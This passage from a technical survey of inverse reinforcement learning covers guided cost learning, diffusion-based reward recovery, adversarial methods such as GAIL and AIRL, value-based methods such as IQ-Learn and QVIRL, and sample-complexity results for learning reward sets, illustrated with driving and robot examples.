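Σ [ max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1) ]².

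It suits tasks such as placing a plate, where the expert makes steady progress towards a goal. It would suit motorway driving less well, since a driver may brake repeatedly without getting closer to a final state. In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty helped in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first penalty, the robot failed to insert the peg.

### Plates and almonds

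Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on three simulated tasks: moving a point through an obstacle course, reaching a target with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole with a seven-jointed arm. The peg task had 26 state dimensions and a cost network with about 16,000 parameters. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and a method that samples near the demonstrations, both extended to neural-network costs. Guided cost learning could generally handle harder tasks. Extra samples seldom helped the other two methods, because each method drew all its samples from the same distribution.

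The experiments on a real PR2 robot were more demanding. In one, which had 32 state dimensions, the robot had to put a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written cost function had made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other, the robot had to pour 15 almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. The success rate for pouring is the share of almonds that ended up in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

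| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy learned with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy for the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Guided cost learning needed 90 sampled trajectories for the plate, compared with 100 for relative entropy IRL, so its advantage came from where the samples lay rather than how many there were.

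The last column matters most for IRL. The policy learned along with the cost poured well, but when the researchers froze the cost and used it to train a new policy for another cup position, only about a third of the almonds reached the cup. Finn and colleagues say that the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost if necessary. That still produces a useful robot, but it removes the main reason to learn a reward instead of cloning behaviour.

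Researchers still build on this method. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same sampled partition function, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses a language model as the sampler to learn a reward for each reasoning step.

### Costs where no samples fall

The loss depends on the cost only along the demonstrations and the samples. Elsewhere, the loss doesn't directly constrain the network's output, which may be far too low. For example, if no demonstration or sample leaves the road, the network could assign a lower cost to the field beside the motorway than to the right-hand lane, and a planner that minimises the cost would then steer into the field.

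Guided cost learning tends to correct such an error during training. The controller moves towards the field, so the next batch contains off-road trajectories, and the update raises their cost. Once training stops, nothing corrects the errors that a planner finds in a new situation, which may explain part of the drop from 84.7% to 34%. Broader sampling helps, and an automated vehicle's existing planner can supply a wide range of candidate trajectories.

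A learner that cannot collect new samples can train a transition model on its recordings and sample from that model. Zeng and colleagues did this in 2023 with offline maximum-likelihood IRL. According to *BiCQL-ML* (2025), their method subtracts a penalty from the reward of any action that has little support in the recordings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this penalty as the method's only substantive new ingredient and warns that errors in the transition model still bias the policy. The penalty steers the policy away from poorly supported actions but provides no evidence about how costly the demonstrator would consider them.

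A robot that can keep practising can correct both its model and its reward. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) do both with a method called MPAIL2, described in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. One network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, and a second, the world model, predicts how an action will change that list. A planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts their results, scores them with the learned reward and value function, and gives the best sequences the most influence on what the robot does. An earlier version, presented in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), introduced the combination of a sampling planner and a learned cost but relied on very large amounts of simulated practice.

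MPAIL2 trains the reward adversarially, without importance weights. It raises the reward of demonstrated transitions and lowers the reward of the robot's own transitions, including those from all its earlier attempts. The earlier attempts matter because the planner evaluates many states that the latest policy would never reach. MPAIL2 also penalizes overly steep changes in the reward.

Han and colleagues tested this on real robots that started with no pre-training, no reward and no record of the expert's actions. In under 40 minutes, a robot learned to pick up and place an object with a success rate of 82%. A diffusion policy, a form of behaviour cloning, reached 12% even though it had the expert's actions. Without the planner the rate fell to 16%, and without the planner and the world model it fell to zero. The 82% comes from the best of several saved versions, which the researchers chose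 after testing, and the final version reached 68%. On a simpler pushing task the best version always succeeded, but the final one succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 94% for cloning.

### Recovering rewards from diffusion models

Diffusion policies can also be a source of rewards. Training adds random noise to the expert's actions, and a network learns which direction leads back. This direction estimates the score, ∇_a log π(a|s), which shows how to change an action to make it more likely. In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α, where α sets the amount of randomness and V(s)/α is the logarithm of the partition function over actions in state s. V does not depend on the action, so

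∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a) / α.

The partition function drops out, so it does not need to be estimated. For the driver whose accelerator position u has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is −100(u − 0.8). With α = 1, integrating it gives Q = −50(u − 0.8)² + c, which has the same peak and curvature as the reward with weights (40, 10) that the Laplace approximation found. The constant c, which measures how good it is to be in this state, cannot be inferred from her choice of pedal position.

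*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output a single number, the energy, and uses its gradient as the denoising direction. An ordinary diffusion network outputs the direction itself, which need not be the gradient of any function, so it could rank action A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the expert behaves as the model assumes, the energy ranks actions within a state correctly. It cannot compare actions across states, because each state's energies include a different unknown added constant.

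On five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, the resulting policy averaged a 93.8% success rate, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Ji and colleagues then used the energy to train new policies by reinforcement learning on two of the tasks. Training with the raw energy plateaued early, because it could encourage the robot to stay in familiar states. When they subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in each state, the new policies did almost as well as policies trained with a detailed hand-designed reward.

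Even so, Q is not a reward, since it includes everything the expert expects to gain later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, separate the two in stages. They first fit Q to the score and require it to be higher at the expert's actions than at slightly altered ones. They then estimate V by averaging exp(Q/α) over actions from a simple reference policy, which is again a sampled partition function, but for one action instead of a whole trajectory. After estimating the missing constant for each state, they calculate the reward from the Bellman equation:

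R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')].

Adding a function c(s) to both Q and V changes this reward by c(s) − γ E[c(s')]. This change is potential shaping with Φ = −c, so estimating the constants requires a further assumption.

Each stage runs once, so training doesn't switch repeatedly between reward and policy. On simulated maze, kitchen, hand and pushing tasks, Chen and colleagues' method matched or exceeded the best existing methods at recovering the reward, and it trained two to three times as fast as the fastest of them. The noise in diffusion training supplies alternatives to the expert's actions, but only in states that the recordings contain, so the reward for a car in the field is still a guess if no recording shows one there.

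## Learning without solving the control problem at every step

Chen and colleagues' staged method fits Q first and then calculates the reward from it. Researchers have used this order since 2010, and it is one of two established ways to avoid solving a forward problem for every candidate reward. In the other, adversarial approach, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as a temporary reward while the learner improves its policy in small steps.

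### Imitation as a contest with a classifier

Suppose that a learner runs maximum causal entropy IRL and then solves the forward problem for the reward it finds. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy this produces, and then designed a method, known as GAIL, that looks for the policy directly. Written with rewards, the IRL problem is

max over r of min over π of { E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }.

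E_E[r] and E_π[r] are the expected discounted rewards of the expert and of policy π, H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and ψ(r) is a penalty that limits overfitting. The inner minimization is the soft forward problem. The outer maximization is a search for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best policy for that reward.

The next step uses the occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a), which is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The expected reward of a policy is Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), so the first two terms combine into Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r. The whole expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, which allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

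min over π of { max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] − H(π) }.

The inner maximum now measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's, and ψ determines the kind of distance. Without a penalty, the reward could grow without limit wherever the two measures differ, so the learner would have to match the expert exactly. That is impractical with finite recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them, which in a large space is most pairs. If ψ instead allows only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the inner maximum is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

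GAIL allows any positive reward and uses the penalty ψ(r) = E_E[ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ]. Substituting this and writing D = 1 − e^(−r) turns the inner maximum into

max over D of E_E[ log D(s,a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ].

This is the usual objective for training a classifier, where D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert. The corresponding reward is r = −log(1 − D). The maximum equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two occupancy measures are the same. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, use the same objective.

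In practice the policy and the classifier are both neural networks. The learner runs its policy, improves the classifier by one gradient step, and then improves the policy by one limited step under the classifier's reward. Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Two methods limited to linear rewards did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a task that involved reaching for a target.

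GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment, about as many as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. Researchers have since applied it to traffic data, as in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) builds on GAIL's objective to imitate several agents at once.

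### Why the converged classifier is not a reward

For a given policy, the best classifier is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Suppose the expert spends 80% of her time in the right-hand lane and the learner spends 50%. Then D is 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62 in the right-hand lane and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 in the left-hand lane, and the rewards are 0.96 and 0.34. The learner therefore drives in the right-hand lane more often. Once it also spends 80% of its time there, D is ½ in both lanes and both rewards are 0.69.

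A constant reward, like a reward of zero, ranks all policies equally. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that a converged classifier cannot train a new policy from scratch. Saving the classifier from an earlier round does not help, because its reward only shows how to correct that round's policy. The last weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm have the same limitation.

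### Separating the reward from the shaping term

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a reward remains at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses the learner's own action probabilities, which are known:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

When the learner matches the expert, D is still ½ everywhere, but this now requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s). So f has converged to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which in the maximum-entropy model is Q(s,a) − V(s). An earlier proposal gave the classifier whole trajectories instead of single actions. Fu and colleagues found that it failed on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks, because such a classifier easily overfits.

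The function f is a valid reward, but a poor one to reuse, because it only restates the expert's policy. AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). This matches the earlier expression when g is the true reward and h is the value function, each up to a constant.

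The split works because g cannot depend on the action or on the next state. A function of s alone can include a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) only if Φ has the same value in every state that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, Φ must be constant, so no shaping can remain in g. This condition fails if the state includes a clock, because no state can lead to both 3:00 and 3:01 in one step.

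### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The first test of transfer used random MDPs with 16 states and four actions. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and when the researchers replaced all the transition probabilities, a new policy trained on that reward was optimal. When the reward could also depend on the action, the new policy was barely better than random.

In the next experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other rewards, and the policy GAIL learned, directed the point along the old path, which was now blocked.

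The hardest test trained an ant-like robot to run forwards and then shrank and disabled two of its four legs. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| GAIL, original policy reused | −58.8 |
| Trajectory classifier, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| Trajectory classifier, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
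| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the robot learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, while with the alternative methods it did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the reward captured the goal of moving forwards. But the score was only about 40% of what the same damaged robot achieved with the true reward, which means that much was lost in either the learned reward or its optimisation.

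Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL on the standard benchmarks, but limiting the reward to states cut its score on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. For example, a state-only reward cannot penalise effort, and it could represent a driver's dislike of harsh braking only if the state included the car's acceleration.

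### Reading a reward off the values

Calculating values from a reward requires solving the forward problem, but the reverse calculation takes one line, which is also the last stage of Chen and colleagues' method:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

Suppose that a driver is behind a slow lorry and that γ = 0.9. A learner has fitted Q-values of 4 for staying behind it and 5 for pulling out. In the maximum-entropy model she pulls out with probability e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 73%, and the value of her present state is log(e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 5.31. Pulling out takes her to an open lane, where she has two actions with Q-values of 6 each, so its value is log(2e⁶) ≈ 6.69. The rewards are

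staying: 4 − 0.9 × 5.31 ≈ −0.78, and pulling out: 5 − 0.9 × 6.69 ≈ −1.02.

The driver usually pulls out, even though the manoeuvre is slightly unpleasant, because the open lane is worth more later. Her policy alone would not be enough to separate her dislike of the manoeuvre from the later benefit of the open lane.

The inferred reward depends on the transition probabilities. If pulling out succeeded only half the time and otherwise left her behind the lorry, the same Q-values would imply a reward of 5 − 0.9 × 6.00 ≈ −0.40. It also depends on the unknown constant in each state's Q-values. Raising both Q-values in the open lane by 1 would not change her predicted choices there, but would lower the inferred reward for pulling out to −1.92.

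### Fitting values by maximum likelihood

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, presented what they describe as the first inverse method that never solves the forward problem. It applies to a special class of problems in which the system has passive dynamics p(s'|s), which describe what happens without control, such as a car coasting. The controller can choose other probabilities for the next state, but it incurs a cost equal to the relative entropy between its choice and the passive dynamics. Each state also has an unknown cost q(s).

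If v(s) is the lowest expected future cost, the optimal controller moves to s' with a probability proportional to p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')). The likelihood of the recorded moves therefore depends only on v, and finding the best v is a convex problem. For tasks that end at a goal, the state cost follows from an explicit formula:

q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')).

Adding a constant to v does not change q, because the two terms cancel. The fixed form of the control cost removes the usual ambiguity, so only one cost function fits a given policy. Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that Ziebart and colleagues' original maximum-entropy method is the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform.

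On grids with obstacles, their method was faster than three earlier IRL algorithms at every size, and the maximum-entropy method took about 20 times as long to produce the same result. The grids were ordinary MDPs, so the special class only approximated them. Even so, the resulting policy's cost was 6% above optimal on a grid of size 9, the smallest mentioned, and 0.3% above on one of size 40. The test supplied exact visit frequencies instead of a finite set of recordings, so it did not measure how much data the method needs.

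Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, brought the idea to ordinary MDPs. They use one function for the reward plus the discounted value, f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s), and count the reward on arrival in a state. The other quantities follow from f:

Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) f(s'), V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a), and r(s) = f(s) − γV*(s).

These satisfy the Bellman equation for any f, so training only has to adjust f until the recorded actions become likely. For each recorded state, the learner evaluates f at the states that each action can lead to. An update therefore needs no sweep over all states, and its computation time grows linearly with the number of actions. The learner must know the transition probabilities, but only around the recorded states.

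The table gives the time in seconds for one gradient step on a grid.

| Number of states | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy with a neural network | Li and Burdick, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.197 |
| 1,225 | 133.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 9,025 | 20,941.9 | 10,466.8 | 3.3 |

The speed advantage at 9,025 states is more than 3,000-fold, but part of it probably comes from the software. The methods ran on different programming tools, and the maximum-entropy method's running time grew faster than the square of the number of states, although each grid cell has only a few neighbours. A version that skipped impossible transitions would narrow the gap.

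Li and Burdick then used the method on people with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight as a physician directed, with and without electrical stimulation. The model had 80,000 states and eight actions. Li and Burdick estimated that 100 gradient steps would take about a minute, compared with two to four weeks for the other methods. The inferred rewards changed under stimulation, moving closer to the physician's instructions for some directions and further away for others. The experiment shows that the method is feasible at that size, but not that its rewards are accurate, because there was no true reward to compare them against.

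### One Q-function in place of a contest

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the same max-min problem as GAIL and remove one of the two players. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so the search can run over Q instead of r. For a fixed Q, the best policy is already known: its action probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting that policy leaves a single maximisation,

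max over Q of E_E[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s₀) ], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

Here E_E is an average over the expert's discounted state-action visits. The expression inside φ is the reward at the expert's transitions, which is trained to be high. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which prevents the learner from raising all values together. One choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). Its squared term keeps rewards from growing without limit and fixes the constants that the expert's behaviour does not determine.

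The objective has a single peak as a function of Q, but not necessarily as a function of a neural network's parameters. With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral, so a second network has to approximate the policy. Training then alternates between the two networks, as in GAIL, but the policy always moves towards a known target.

With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On the ant it scored 4,363, compared with 4,700 for the expert and 2,299 for GAIL. On a one-legged hopping robot, its inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards in the environment where it was trained. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and cannot be reused unchanged when the dynamics change.

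### Adding uncertainty about the reward

IQ-Learn returns a single reward even where the demonstrations contain little evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, which instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards. Like Bayesian IRL, QVIRL updates a prior distribution using the demonstrations, but it represents the uncertainty in terms of Q-values.

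For each state and action, QVIRL's neural network outputs a mean Q-value, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines how strongly this Q-value is correlated with others. Together these define a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values, which the Bellman equation converts into a distribution over rewards. The state value V is the largest of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussians is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a standard method from 1961 that combines the actions two at a time.

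The correlations matter because a reward is the difference between two values. If Q(s,a) and V(s') each have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, then with γ = 0.9 the reward has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35. If their correlation is 0.95, the errors largely cancel and the reward's standard deviation falls to about 0.32. Ignoring this correlation would overstate the standard deviation by a factor of about four.

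Bajgar and colleagues first tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a much slower sampling method that served as the reference. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier fast method that does not model uncertainty about Q, was 52.1%.

QVIRL also works on larger problems. Learning Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740. The differences are within the margin of error. In a simulated lunar lander, a learner that used QVIRL's uncertainty to choose the starting states for new demonstrations did much better than one that chose them at random.

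Using the uncertainty to act cautiously was less successful. On the small grids, QVIRL policies optimised for the worst 10% of plausible rewards scored 49.7 on that measure, compared with 49.0 for policies that ignored the uncertainty. Under the true reward, the cautious policies scored lower, at 66.9 compared with 70.8. The uncertainty estimates also need training data from outside the demonstrations, such as the learner's own attempts, because the training objective does not constrain the estimates in states that the data does not cover.

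### Stability, practice and dependence on the dynamics

| Method | What training adjusts | Practice in the environment | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | A policy and a classifier | Essential | Constant |
| AIRL | A policy and a structured classifier | Essential | Function of the state, free of the dynamics under its assumptions |
| Li and Burdick | One function | None, but needs transition probabilities | Calculated from those probabilities |
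| IQ-Learn | Q, plus a policy for continuous actions | Optional | Depends on the training dynamics |
| QVIRL | A distribution over Q | Optional, but recommended | A distribution, calculated from sampled transitions |

Adversarial training is harder to keep stable because each network's target moves whenever the other changes. Garg and colleagues report that these methods are sensitive to settings and small implementation details. Value methods can also be unstable. One version of IQ-Learn, with a different limit on the reward, was hard to stabilise on complex tasks, and a successor, LS-IQ, changed the penalty on rewards partly to improve stability.

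All but one of the adversarial methods for learning from demonstrations in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's survey train by acting in the environment, which is a serious drawback for a car on a public road. IQ-Learn, by contrast, can train on recorded demonstrations alone, using the expert's transitions in place of the learner's own. Trained this way, it matched the expert on one small control task with a single demonstration.

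AIRL has the advantage when the learned reward must still work after the dynamics change, provided that the true reward depends only on the state. IQ-Learn also has a state-only variant, but the paper's main results do not include a test similar to the disabled ant. AIRL's extra structure brings little benefit to a designer who only needs a policy for familiar conditions.

### Do value features generalise?

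A reward can often be a simple function of a few features, such as speed and following distance, but the value of a state also depends on what may happen afterwards. Two drivers with the same speed and following distance are in states of very different value if one is about to miss her exit. Features that are sufficient to represent the reward may therefore be inadequate to represent the value, and a fitted value function may generalise poorly to new roads even if the driver's preferences stay the same.

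Small errors in value can also cause large errors in reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of about 1 per step, values are around 100, so a 1% error in one state's value is as large as the reward for a step.

Some evidence supports this concern. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that writing the value as a weighted sum of features does not make the cost a weighted sum of features, because the formula connecting them is nonlinear. They found it essential to adapt the features during training when there were few of them relative to the size of the state space. Li and Burdick saw the accuracy of the inferred reward rise and then fall while the recorded actions kept becoming more likely, a sign of overfitting. They suggest stopping training early, but it is difficult to know when to stop without the true reward.

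One reply is to use different features for the value and the cost. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest learning the value with features that suit it, calculating the cost at many states, and fitting a simple cost function to the results by regression. Garg and colleagues propose a similar final step for IQ-Learn. Neural networks that learn their own features also weaken the objection, as the hopper and Atari results show. But these tests took place in the training environment, and none compared value features with reward features on new roads or new dynamics. The regression step is sensible, but it cannot remove shaping that the chosen cost features can represent.

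### Faster rates with two penalties

GAIL and IQ-Learn both penalize the reward and the policy, mainly to make training work. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues proved that these penalties can also reduce the amount of data required. Their algorithm subtracts τ times the relative entropy between the learner's policy and a reference policy. If the reference chooses all actions equally often, this is the usual entropy bonus. The algorithm also penalizes the squared reward, averaged over states and actions from both the expert and the learner, with strength α.

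In each episode, the algorithm plans a policy using optimistic estimates for poorly explored actions, runs it once and updates the reward. Its error is measured by the gap between the highest value of the penalised objective that any allowed reward could reach against the learner's average policy and the lowest value that any policy could reach against the average reward. This gap is zero at an exact solution. After K episodes with N expert trajectories, it is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes twice as much data, whereas the usual rates of 1/√K and 1/√N require four times as much.

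The improvement comes from the curvature that the penalties add to the objective. Without them, the objective is linear in the reward, so a sampling error of size 1/√N can carry over directly to the result. Near the peak of a curved objective, an error of that size changes the result only by its square, 1/N.

The proof assumes trajectories of fixed length, rewards between −1 and 1, and a convex set of possible reward functions. The reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set. The proof also assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that the set of value functions contains the exact result of every Bellman update the algorithm might make. The sets of reward and value functions must both have limited complexity, and α and τ must be fixed and positive.

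The bound does not apply to the ordinary gap in performance between expert and learner. Part of the required number of episodes grows as 1/(τε), where ε is the allowed gap, and the penalty shifts the solution by an amount that can be proportional to τ. Making that shift as small as ε requires a τ of about ε, which brings the number of episodes back to order 1/ε². Zhou and colleagues state that their result is therefore consistent with earlier lower bounds, under which imitating an expert who acts randomly can require about 1/ε² demonstrations. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they cite a 2024 proof that behaviour cloning needs only about 1/ε demonstrations and no practice.

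## How much data and computation are provably enough

Zhou and colleagues' faster rates, like Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bounds, are guarantees about imitation. A designer who wants to reuse a learned reward in new conditions, such as on a wet road, needs a guarantee about the reward itself. Because many rewards fit any behaviour, such a guarantee must specify what the learner should recover. Theorists have mostly chosen the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, following a 2021 proposal by Metelli and colleagues. They leave the choice among these rewards for later, so their analyses measure only how hard it is to identify the set.

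When the states fit in a table, an algorithm can learn the feasible set, but it may need many samples. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² samples, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the allowed error. With H = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ samples for the single-car motorway model, ignoring constant factors.

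Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and theorists usually begin by assuming a linear MDP. In a linear MDP, a known function φ turns each state and action into a list of d features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

R(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), and P(s'|s,a) = μ(s')·φ(s,a).

The learner does not know θ or μ, and both may change from step to step. At each step of a linear MDP, every distribution over next states is a combination of the same d building blocks, however many states there are. This is a strong assumption. If transitions were deterministic, for example, the model would need at least as many features as there are different next states. Under this assumption, though, some algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning need an amount of data that depends on d and not on S.

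### One exceptional state

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that this assumption does not make the feasible set learnable. Their counterexample has one-step trajectories, two actions and a single feature, which is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The reward is therefore θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in every state.

If the expert takes action 1 everywhere, every θ ≥ 0 fits her behaviour. If she takes action 2 in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while all the others still require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 fits. A single state can therefore determine whether the feasible set contains a range of rewards or only the zero reward. To find out, the learner has to check practically every state, even if it can choose which states to ask the expert about. The number of expert samples must therefore grow at least in proportion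 to S, and no finite number is enough for a continuous state space.

The linear structure connects the rewards and transitions of different states, but not the expert's choices in them. Lazzati and colleagues also considered assuming that nearby states have similar features, but the same counterexample shows that this is not enough. Assuming that the expert's chosen actions have similar features in nearby states does help. However, the learner then just reconstructs the expert's policy from a fine covering of the state space, and the covering may need very many points.

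A learner that already knows the expert's policy cannot miss an exceptional state. Only the transitions are unknown, and the linear structure lets the learner estimate them from a number of exploratory episodes that grows as H⁵d²/ε². This case is mostly of theoretical interest. The learner can look up the policy in every state if the expert is a computer program, but not if the expert is a human driver. Even with a program as the expert, no algorithm can list infinitely many rewards, and Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm for this case cannot be implemented.

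In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) extend the negative result to imperfect experts whose shortfall lies in a known range, and to several broader classes of MDP. They conclude that IRL needs stronger assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning to use data efficiently when the target is the feasible set.

### A score for every reward

The remedy is to change the target. Instead of asking whether a reward makes the expert exactly optimal, Lazzati and colleagues measure how far from optimal it makes her:

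C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r).

J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under the reward function r, and J^E(r) is the expected total reward of the expert's policy under r. The score is zero for every reward function in the feasible set and positive for all others.

In one example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup. She slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so she always eats the muffin.

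| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, the others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead of muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, even the nearly correct one that puts the cake slightly ahead. The score distinguishes that reward from the one that makes the soup best and the muffin bad. But the reward in the last row also scores 0.01, even though it ranks the soup first and the cake last. Lazzati and colleagues accept this because someone who only eats muffins provides no evidence about how she compares cake with soup. Similarly, a reward for driving can have a low score and still be badly wrong about manoeuvres that the driver never makes.

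The score also depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying the third reward by 0.005 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01 without changing which policies are optimal, so a low score means little unless the candidate rewards have similar scales.

The score removes the sudden jump in the counterexample. Suppose there are a million equally likely states. The reward with θ = 1 scores 0 if the expert always takes action 1, and one millionth if the expert takes a different action in one state. A learner that misses this exception now makes a negligible error.

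### Exploring once and testing many rewards

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a candidate reward and estimates whether its score is below a chosen threshold. It has two phases.

In the exploration phase, the learner tries out actions without any reward. For linear MDPs, it uses an existing reward-free exploration algorithm, which collects enough data to plan well for any reward specified later. This phase does not use the demonstrations.

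The classification phase starts when someone supplies a candidate reward:

1. The learner averages the expert's features at each step over the demonstrations and multiplies the averages by the candidate's weights. This gives an estimate of J^E(r).
2. It plans for the candidate reward with the exploration data, which gives an estimate of J*(r).
3. It subtracts the first estimate from the second and accepts the reward if the difference is at most the threshold.

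The learner does not have to interact with the environment again, so the same data can serve any number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated scores are within ε of the true ones if the learner has, apart from constants and further logarithmic factors,

(H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) expert trajectories and (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) exploration episodes.

Neither number depends on S. If the threshold is ε, the algorithm accepts every reward in the feasible set and rejects every reward with a true score above 2ε.

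The amounts of data required are still large. With a horizon of 10 steps, 15 features and an error ε of 0.5, the leading term for expert trajectories, H³d/ε², is 60,000, and the leading term for exploration episodes, H⁵d²/ε², is 90 million. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so scores can range from 0 to 20, and an error of 0.5 is 2.5% of that range. At one decision per second, 10 steps cover only 10 seconds of driving. Doubling the horizon with the same ε multiplies the term for expert trajectories by 8 and the term for exploration episodes by 32.

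These are upper bounds, and the true requirements may be much lower. For finite tables, Lazzati and colleagues proved a lower bound on the amount of exploration needed, which matches CATY-IRL's requirement apart from logarithmic factors, but they proved none for linear MDPs. Their paper contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence about how much data the algorithm needs in practice. They say the assumptions of a linear MDP are too strong for many real applications.

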